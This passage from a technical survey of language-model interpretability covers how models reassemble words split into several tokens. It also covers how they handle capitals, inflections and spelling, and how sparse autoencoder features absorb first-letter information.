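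The training procedure also has an effect. In a comparison of two JumpReLU autoencoders for the same layer, the damage to the token's rank was much smaller for Gemma Scope than for an independent developer's version. One suggested explanation is that Gemma Scope's decoder vectors, which all have length one, may make each removal smaller.

The choice of autoencoder matters less for some tokens than for others. Cho and colleagues checked whether Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features for the same token disturbed about the same number of later layers. The numbers were about the same for 93% of pairs involving code or mathematics, such as "operatorname", but for only 29% of pairs involving function words. Their example of a function word is "al" in layer 22, where removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.38 with one autoencoder and 2.72 with the other. Both features' labels refer to the citation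 abbreviation "et al.", so this category isn't limited to grammatical words.

Training text, size, training procedure and later conversion still vary together across the three families, and for Llama Scope the language model varies too. Separating their effects would require training autoencoders for a Gemma model with the Llama Scope procedure, or the reverse, and measuring both with a lens that suits the model.

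## How words split into several tokens are put back together

A feature for a single token is of limited use when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Models still handle such words well, so they must combine the pieces somewhere. Researchers call this process detokenization, and most of the evidence places it in the early layers, where single-word neurons and features are also found.

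### Neurons that respond to the end of a split word

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*. They had made almost no progress in understanding the early MLP layers of ordinary models, so they trained models with a different activation function, in which a layer's large activations suppress its small ones. Many early neurons in these models respond to a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. They activate on the word's last token, which is the first position at which the model has the complete word. For example, one neuron activates on "arian" after "Libert", and another on "ing" after "Trend".

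Neurons in the last layers often do the reverse, splitting words back into tokens. One is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time.

Elhage and colleagues judged neurons mainly by their strongest examples, and later warned that these show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, when they searched ordinary Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two parts mean something different together. For each compound, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of the two words.

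On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model is active on "prime factors" and on "International Coven", the beginning of a longer phrase. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were a fragment of German words starting with "Schönhe".

The model can identify a phrase by combining several neurons that each also respond to other phrases. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security", and any other phrase activates only one of them, to at most 2. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but the sum of their activations is 3 on "social security" and at most 2 on everything else. Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three real neurons from one layer and got nearly perfect separation. The feature for the phrase is therefore a direction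 across several neurons.

Two-token phrases are well suited to detectors that share neurons because only one such phrase can end at any given position. Two of these detectors are never needed at once, so they can't interfere the way simultaneously active features do.

### Detokenization as a stage of processing

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that all language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. In the second stage, the model builds more abstract features. In the third, it turns them into candidate predictions, and in the fourth, it suppresses unneeded candidates. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and several stages can overlap in one layer.

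The evidence for the first stage comes from deleting layers and measuring attention. Deleting the first layer of a GPT-2 or Pythia model ruined its predictions, while deleting a middle layer did little damage. Attention heads in early layers also put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do.

Neither result shows that the model assembles words. In the Pythia models, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token and can't combine it with earlier ones. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and removing it would badly hurt performance even on text with no split words. Attention to nearby tokens also helps with grammar and set phrases.

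### Reading the whole word from its last token

Researchers have also tested more directly whether the model's activations represent the complete word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first checked whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while leaving endings such as "ing" in place. A simple classifier then classified each string by comparing the vector at its last token with those of known words and nonwords.

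The classifier's accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and rose to 89% by layer 13. When it used the next-to-last token instead, it reached only 61%. The difference it detects therefore depends on the word being complete, not only on its pieces often occurring together.

The researchers next split words that the vocabulary stores whole, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of ordinary context and compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding matrix. By layer 15, the closest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of the words this happened in at least one layer. The match rate fell in later layers, possibly because the vector increasingly represents the next token instead of the current one.

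Words that the tokenizer always splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last token into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 77.4% of the words, the vector from at least one layer produced the correct word. The other 22.6% may have no whole-word representation, or one that doesn't work as input.

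### Losing track of the pieces

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vector that comes to represent a whole word still represents the word's individual tokens. For each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they trained a set of linear classifiers, called probes, to identify nearby tokens from the vector at one position. One probe identifies the current token, another the previous token, and so on.

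At the last token of a split word or a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers, both for the current token and for the tokens before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at most other positions. At a one-token name, the probes could still identify the preceding token nearly every time.

Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for finding the units that a model treats as single words. It is based on the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, the score is

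$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}.$$

Here $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. The other two terms cover the two tokens preceding each position in the sequence. $D_{\text{inside}}$ adds up the drops for preceding tokens within the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ adds up the drops for those before it. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into " Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose the probes completely lose the last piece at its own position and every earlier piece at the positions after it, while tokens outside the word stay as readable as before. The whole word scores 4/7, or 0.57. The fragment "g" plus "ary" scores 0, because the drops for " Cal" now count against it.

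The score works rather poorly. On 500 Wikipedia articles with Llama-2-7B, it recovered about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were split words or names. It found under 2% of all the split words in the text. With Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, and many of the others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so it splits fewer words.

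"Erasure" is also too strong a term. The repeated-word experiment shows that the model can often reproduce all of a word's tokens from the vector at the last one, so that vector must still determine the tokens, even where a linear probe can't recover them. The model probably changes how it represents them, from a list of tokens to something closer to one word.

### How attention finds the earlier pieces

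To combine "sap" and "iens" into "sapiens", an attention head at "iens" has to copy information from "sap". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that one can see this preference in the weights of GPT-2 Small without running it on any text. The input to layer 0 is a token embedding plus a position embedding, so each attention score splits into separate terms for tokens and positions. The term that compares the current token $i$ with an earlier token $j$ in head $h$ is

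$$\frac{e_i\, W_h\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W_h$ combines two of the head's learned matrices, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ rescale the inputs. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. For "iens" in head 7, " sap" ranked first and "Al", which gives "Aliens", ranked second. For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

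They then checked each head against counts of token pairs in web text. Head 7 scored 0.88 at ranking the tokens that actually precede a given token above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly attends to other copies of the current token. The position terms also increase attention to nearby tokens, so the first layer tends to attend to nearby tokens that are likely to belong with the current one.

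The example of " Jackson" shows that the weights favour common pairs in general, not only pieces of one word. A model also needs to combine tokens selectively, because a word that is already one token shouldn't absorb the word before it. Kamoda and colleagues leave open how GPT-2 does this.

Llama-2-7B seems to attend selectively to earlier tokens of the same word. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended to the first much more strongly than one-token words attended to the word before them. In later layers, it attended to the first token less.

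### Comparing splits that work with splits that fail

Attention weights show where a head looks, but not whether the information it copies is what the model uses to form the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this with activation patching. They used words that exist as one token in Llama-2-7B and gave the model each word twice, once whole and once split into two valid tokens. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors:

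$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x_{\text{split}},\, x_{\text{whole}}\right).$$

Both vectors are taken after layer 30, the second-to-last layer, at the word's last token. A canonicity near 1 means that the model represents the split word in nearly the same way as the whole word.

When a split has higher canonicity, the model's predictions also tend to be closer to those it makes after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, the model makes almost the same predictions after " ad" plus "vanced" as after "advanced", but after " advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

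Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs, each with one successful split and one failed split that share a token:

| What the pair shares | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | " po" + "or" (0.91) | " err" + "or" (0.48) |
| First token | " fo" + "lder" (0.94) | " fo" + "od" (0.51) |

The numbers in brackets are canonicities. In the first row, both words end in the same token, so any difference at the last position must have come from the first token through attention. In the second row, both words start with the same token, which attention can copy from, and the main difference is the token already at the last position.

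For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. If $c$ is the similarity to the successful word's whole-token vector, the share of the gap that the patch closes is

$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

The patch doesn't repair the failed word. Copying from "poor" into "error" succeeds if the model ends up representing "poor".

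When the first tokens differed, patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to 0.91, which would be full success. No other single component had as large an effect. Patching layer 0 had no effect, although its attention heads could in principle copy from the first token. The patched model's top prediction matched the one for the successful word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word instead raised the match rate only to 3.9%.

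Layer 1 attention also carries information between ordinary words, but the effect is about eight times as large between pieces of a split word. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words.

When the second tokens differed, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the attention outputs within these pairs were already almost identical (average cosine similarity 0.95). Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization has two steps, in which attention brings in the first token and the MLP combines it with the second.

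The 53% for the MLP is weaker evidence for the second step than it looks, because an MLP's output at "lder" depends on that token whatever comes before it. Part of the effect could therefore come from copying information about "lder" alone. A better comparison would copy the output at "lder" from a word with a different first token. Word pairs that share their last token provide cleaner evidence. Patching the layer 2 MLP in these pairs closed 28% of the gap, and since the last token was the same in both words, the MLP's output must have depended on the first token too.

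### The attention heads that carry the signal

Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, much more than the 24% expected if the separate effects simply added up, so the heads seem to work jointly. Nearly all of the effect came from what the heads copied from the first token, not from how strongly they attended to it.

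The heads' outputs point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so the heads don't copy over a finished word. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, which makes 0.053 a real but weak tendency. Words whose outputs pointed more towards the embedding tended to have more successful splits, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

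### Words in three or more pieces

Words split into more tokens take more layers to put back together. Busigin and Pinter took words of up to six tokens and paired those that differ only in the first token, such as "anticipation" and "participation", which start with " ant" and " part" and share "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They then patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer after which the patch closed at least 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for words of two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six, so each token after the third adds less than one layer on average.

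Part of the reason is that the middle tokens pass information along. To test this, the researchers replaced the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from the failed run. The tokens there are the same in both words, so the replacement changes only what those positions have received from the first token. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

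Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it, as one would expect if information moves along the word step by step. Disturbing all the middle positions at once did up to 1.6 times the combined damage of disturbing each one separately. The positions can therefore partly stand in for one another, which may explain why long words need so few extra layers.

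### Differences between models

In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied, attention first brings in the earlier piece of the word, and an MLP then uses it. The number of layers this takes differs between models, depending on how they encode position. GPT-2 and others add a learned vector for each absolute position. Newer models mostly use rotary encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention scores of distant tokens.

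The table shows the first layer after which the patch closes 80% of the gap:

| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Layer count, width and training text don't divide the models this way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for example, share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J reassembles two-piece words by layer 1, while GPT-Neo takes until layer 5. One possible reason is that a rotary head can easily pick out the previous token, whereas a GPT-2 head must first compute which position that is. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation. The twelve existing models differ in many ways at once, so a proper test would train two models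 that differ only in how they encode position.

In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so most of the information that determines the word arrives later. This seems to conflict with the weight analysis, which found a head in GPT-2 Small's first layer that attends from "iens" to " sap". But attending to the right piece is only the first step in putting the word back together, and the two analyses used models of different sizes.

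### Predicting whether a split will work

By layer 2, Llama-2-7B's activations indicate whether the model will recover the word. Busigin and Pinter averaged the last-token vectors for the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity and for the 20% with the lowest, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new split's position along this direction predicts whether the model will recover the word. The prediction scored 0.94 (0.5 is chance) for words without context and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. In the other models, it scored between 0.76 and 0.94 without context.

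These scores leave out the middle 60% of splits, which would be the hardest to classify. The direction may also reflect something simpler than the state of the word, such as the identity of the last token. Many of the published failures end in a single letter, such as " show" plus "n" and " media" plus "n", and the vector at that position certainly encodes the letter. The researchers kept all splits of a word in the same test group, but different words can end in the same token. A predictor given only the last token might also do well, and comparing its scores with these would show how much the direction adds.

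### Looking words up or composing them

Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Busigin and Pinter about what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues think that models have an inner lexicon, a stored set of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. In their view, attention gathers the pieces of a word and the MLPs retrieve the matching entry.

Researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked at the second piece for MLP outputs that resembled the embedding of the whole word. Such outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing them reduced the share of words readable from the residual stream from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because it removes the outputs that resemble the word and then checks whether the residual stream still resembles the word.

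A second test avoids the circularity. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Split name | 88% |
| Split name, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split name, outputs resembling the country removed | 41% |

The outputs that resemble the country clearly matter for using the word, although they may also be larger than the random ones.

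Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval because they found no threshold when they multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, and then declined. They reason that if the MLP looked words up, canonicity should have jumped at the point where the MLP found the right entry.

But this experiment can't distinguish the two accounts. If $m$ is the stream before the MLP and $v$ is the MLP's output, scaling $v$ by $\alpha$ gives $m + \alpha v$, whose direction changes smoothly with $\alpha$ even if $v$ came from a lookup table. We would expect a jump only in how the MLP's output responds to its input. One could test for this by gradually strengthening the signal from attention and measuring whether the MLP's output changes gradually or suddenly.

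The competing accounts are also more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer. Any account must also assume that the model stores some knowledge of particular words, because nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from the tokens "pat" and "rolling". An MLP can hold this knowledge in its weights, and its output can still vary smoothly with its input.

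Busigin and Pinter found that deleting any single MLP after layer 3 barely affects canonicity, but Kaplan and colleagues found important outputs in later layers. The two studies may be measuring different things, since the first used similarity near the end of the network and the second used similarity to an embedding at intermediate layers.

How much a model has to store may vary between words and between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They rotated the whole set of sums to match the whole-word vectors as closely as possible, then compared each sum with the vector for its whole word. The match was good throughout Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but poor in Llama 3 and 3.1 after the embedding layer. When the Llama models received both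 pieces together, the match in their middle layers was much better.

Addition also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for root words such as "limit", which the researchers split into "li" and "mit". A model could plausibly build the first kind mostly from its parts and rely on memory for the second. However, a good match after rotation shows only that the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, not that the model performs addition.

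### What artificial splits leave out

The patching experiments cover only words that also exist as one token, since measuring canonicity requires a whole-word vector for comparison. These are mostly common words, and the model has learned their meanings from the whole token. In training, they were rarely or never split into pieces, such as " po" and "or" for " poor". Rare words and technical terms appeared only in pieces, and Busigin and Pinter say their method can't show whether the same mechanism handles them.

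Models can keep much of their performance when text is split artificially. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the normal tokens in 20 benchmarks with random splits of the same text. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. When every character was its own token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

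These percentages slightly overstate how much accuracy the models kept, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 62.1%, so it kept 81% of its score. If guessing gives 25%, Llama kept only 72% of its accuracy above that level.

Most of this robustness depends on instruction tuning, later training on how to answer requests. Zheng and colleagues found that models without it often processed a prompt split into characters correctly but replied in garbled spelling, apparently continuing the prompt as if it were misspelled text. Combining the pieces and writing a fluent answer are separate abilities, so a bad answer doesn't prove that detokenization failed. Splitting words into characters can even improve accuracy, as it did when Llama counted letters, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when each letter was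 a token.

Models handle unusual word splits less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found average losses of 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces per word. These languages also tend to have less training text, which could be part of the reason. Fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone made the models more robust in other languages too, so at least some of this robustness isn't tied to particular words.

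The best evidence that models recombine words their tokenizer always splits comes from giving those words their own tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at a word's last piece, from the earliest layer where the model could repeat the word, converted it into a new embedding and added it to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary. They trained only a small adjustment to the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% before the change. Using the average of the pieces' embeddings instead gave 47.3%. The vector at the last piece therefore contains information about the word that the average of the embeddings lacks.

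In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) observed that models rebuild longer fragments before they recover the full word, so they extended this method by adding such fragments to the vocabulary. This shortened the token sequences further while preserving performance, especially for languages with little training data that don't use the Latin alphabet.

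## Capital letters, inflections and misspellings

If a slightly changed word is also in the vocabulary, the model receives a different single token. Otherwise, the tokenizer splits the word into fragments.

| Change | Usual effect on a common word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | Another single token | " follow" and " Follow" |
| Leading space | Another single token | " on" and "on" |
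| Inflection | Another single token | " follow" and " follows" |
| British or American spelling | Another single token | " program" and " programme" |
| Typing mistake | Several fragments | "development" and "de", "vel", "oment" |

The division is only rough, because many words have no single token for their all-capitals form, so capitals can split a word too. A typing mistake can also produce another real word, such as "form" for "from". The model then receives an ordinary token, and only the context can reveal the mistake.

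### One feature for several forms, or one for each

Some features respond to several forms of a word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B (layer 3, feature 1085) that responds to variants of "short", including "SHORT". Cho and colleagues found features in GPT-2 Small that respond to different words with the same stem, as well as to inflections of a single word. Their feature for "climbing" also responds to "climb", "climbed", "climbs" and "climber", and their feature for "Egyptian" also responds to "Egypt" and "Egyptians".

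In other cases each form has its own feature. In an autoencoder for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature (7112) for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another (7657) for tokens that start with a capital "L". The capital-letter feature is active in "LIFT" and "Louise". The lowercase one is active on "la" in "naplaćuje" and "li" in "Søli", so it depends on the first letter of the token, even when the token doesn't start the word.

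They detect such splits with a classifier limited to a few features, giving it first the most useful feature, then the best two, and so on. At each step they compute the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. An increase of more than 0.03 counts as a split. For the letter "L", the second feature raises the score by about 0.08, and each further feature adds less than 0.01. For "N", even the second feature adds almost nothing. By this measure, splits are more common in autoencoders that allow fewer active features per token, so whether upper and lower case share a feature depends partly on the autoencoder.

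Neurons vary in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues compared near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 Medium, distinguishing, for example, "an" on its own from "an" at the start of "anagram" and inside "Gigantism". Some duplicates responded alike in all three positions, and others did not.

Keeping the forms apart is useful to a model because "they" takes "follow" rather than "follows", and British spellings make further British spellings more likely. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to plurals or to particular verb forms, whatever the word. These neurons occur throughout the network, unlike the single-word neurons. The model could therefore represent "follows" as a combination of the word and its ending.

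Capitals can also affect processing long after the first layers. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compares attention to a target written normally with attention to it in emphatic or alternating capitals. Both styles increased attention to the target, most sharply at layer 24. The model may detect the capitals earlier, because the tokens differ from the start. Alternating capitals also tend to break a word into fragments, so their effect may come partly from the splitting.

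### Why purity can't settle the question

Cho and colleagues' purity score, the share of a feature's 20 strongest activations that fall on one word, might seem to show which forms a model treats alike. But the score merges forms that differ in capitals, spacing or inflection before counting them. Three invented features for "follow" show what this leaves out:

| Token | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
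|---|---|---|---|
| " follow" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| " Follow" | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| " follows" | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Feature A responds equally to every form of a word, B responds most strongly to one form, and C responds to only one form. All three have a purity of 1 as long as no other word appears in the list.

The gap between the two highest activations helps only if each form appears once in the list, which is uncertain. If each form does appear once, Feature A would have a gap of 0, and the test for single-token features would exclude it and any other feature that responds equally to several forms. The real feature for "follow" has a purity of 1.00 and a gap of 0.40, so under the same assumption no other form activates it more than 60% as strongly as the top one.

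Forms missing from the list are also hard to interpret. " FOLLOW" could be missing because the feature doesn't respond to it, or because it is rare in the text. Running each form through the encoder would show whether the feature responds to it.

Even a feature like A wouldn't prove that the model treats the forms alike. An autoencoder describes each token with several features, so it could represent " Follow" with the "follow" feature plus one for initial capitals, and later layers could use both. A better test would replace the vector at " follow" in a sentence with the vector at " follows". If the model treated the forms alike, its predictions would stay the same.

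### Letters inside a token

A model could more easily relate "follow" to "FOLLOW" or recognize a misspelling if it had information about how its tokens are spelled. But it receives " follow" as a single unit, with no indication that the word contains an "f". It has to learn spellings from text, probably from places where words are spelled out letter by letter, listed alphabetically or given beside their abbreviations.

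Gurnee and colleagues found "alphabet neurons" in GPT-2 Medium. Each responds most strongly to a single letter standing alone as a token, and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron recurs across copies of the model. Some letters have several near-duplicate neurons.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how well four models with about 7 billion parameters could spell tokens of at least five lowercase letters. After three examples of words written out letter by letter, Llama-3-8B spelled 94% of the tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 59% correctly. All four models got the first letter right at least 94% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later position.

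The token embeddings contain only part of this information. Hiraoka and Inui trained a small neural network for each letter position to identify the letter from a token's embedding. With embeddings from three of the models, the networks identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was lower on later letters and fell further and further behind that of the model's own spelling. With Amber's embeddings, they did much worse even on the first letter.

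A linear classifier couldn't extract the letters from the embeddings at all. This is surprising because Chanin and colleagues identified first letters in Gemma-2-2B with linear classifiers. The most likely reason for the difference is that they used vectors from inside the network. Layer 0 may turn information in the embedding into a form that a linear classifier can use, much as single-word neurons extend the embedding. The two studies also used different models and sets of tokens, so a proper comparison would train the same classifier before and after layer 0 of one model.

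Hiraoka and Inui then applied their classifiers to deeper layers while a model was spelling a word. To predict the "k" in "token", for example, they used the vector at the "o" just before it. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer. In Llama-3-8B, this layer is a little before the middle of the network. They conclude that the later layers reconstruct the spelling.

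The jump in accuracy could also come from copying. The classifier reads the position where the model is about to write the next letter, which comes after the word, so accuracy would jump when an attention head copied the spelling there. Chanin and colleagues observed that in Gemma-2-2B, attention moves the first letter from the word to the answer position around layer 18 of 26. Some rise is inevitable anyway, because the last layers have to contain the letter that the model is about to write.

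The first letter also seems to involve partly different neurons from the second and third. Hiraoka and Inui estimated how much each neuron contributed to each correct letter, and kept those that ranked in the top 1% for at least 750 of 1,000 tokens. The largest group of these neurons contributed only to the first letter, while the second and third letters had more neurons in common.

### Features for first letters

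Sparse autoencoders also contain features for first letters. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the vector at the new word, then looked for the autoencoder feature whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. Usually one feature, or at most a few, stood out clearly.

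None of the autoencoders matched the probes. The first-letter features were precise but missed many words when few features could be active per token. Allowing more active features helped them find more of the right words but also made them active on wrong ones. In the first half of the model, about 25 to 50 active features per token gave the best balance.

The model does use these features. Chanin and colleagues set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and another letter's feature to its usual strength. With the best autoencoders for layers 7 to 9, the model often switched to the new letter, but it switched completely for some words and not at all for others.

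### Feature absorption

A first-letter feature can miss a word because another feature already represents the word's first letter. Feature 6510, in the same layer 3 autoencoder as the "short" feature (1085), is active on most tokens that start with "S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It is not active on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Only feature 1085 is active there.

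Feature 1085 contains the missing information. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But on " short" it activates about five times as strongly as 6510 normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablating features and measuring the change in the logit of the correct first letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Ablating feature 1085 had no significant effect when they first removed the "S" direction from its decoder vector. The feature for the word has therefore absorbed the information about its first letter.

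Someone reading the examples that activate feature 6510 would probably label it "tokens that start with S" and miss the exception, because finding it requires looking for tokens that start with "S" but don't activate the feature. Absorption could explain some of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in features with clear labels. It also means that the decoder vector of a single-token feature can represent more than the token's identity.

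The autoencoder's training encourages absorption. Suppose that $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the rest of what the model represents about " short". Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The vector at " short" is $s + t$, while another word with "S" contributes $s$ without $t$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders that differ in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

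| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder vector | Activation on " short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta t$ | $s$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| "Short" | $t$ | $t + \delta s$ | $1$ |

The reconstruction of " short" is perfect for every $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t.$$

Other words with "S" are unaffected, since their vectors don't contain $t$. But the total activation on " short" is $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on total activation is lowest at $\delta = 1$. The "S" feature is then inactive on " short", and the other feature alone represents what the two represented together.

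This proof lets the second decoder vector grow longer than 1, which many autoencoders don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, the "short" feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. The total is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the incentive is weaker but still present.

Experiments on artificial data agree with the theory. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four features on vectors built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as " short" occurs only with "starts with S", the more specific feature absorbed the general one.

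Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general direction varied, the general feature stayed weakly active, which let the autoencoder account for the variation. In one example with both directions at full strength, the general feature's activation was 0.22 and the specific feature's was 1.27. The formula for decoder vectors of length one gives these values at a $\delta$ of about 0.78.

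Training also favors merging features in autoencoders that have no penalty on total activation. In a BatchTopK autoencoder, merging two features into one leaves room for another, which improves the reconstruction. This kind of autoencoder also showed clear absorption in an artificial test.

### Measuring and reducing absorption

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues begin with the tokens that a probe classifies correctly but on which every feature for that letter is inactive. For each token, they estimate the effect of removing each active feature. They count the token as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect meets two conditions:

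- Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect is larger than the second-largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report similar results for a range of other values.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for the smaller models Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or fewer active features per token, but showed no obvious trend across layers. Larger autoencoders have more room for specific features like "short", each of which can leave a gap in a more general feature.

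The measure probably underestimates the problem because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information and cases where the general feature is still weakly active. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the first-letter information to another position, so removing a feature at the word itself has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version that calculates how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes, without removing any features. It would work in every layer, but wouldn't show that the model uses the information.

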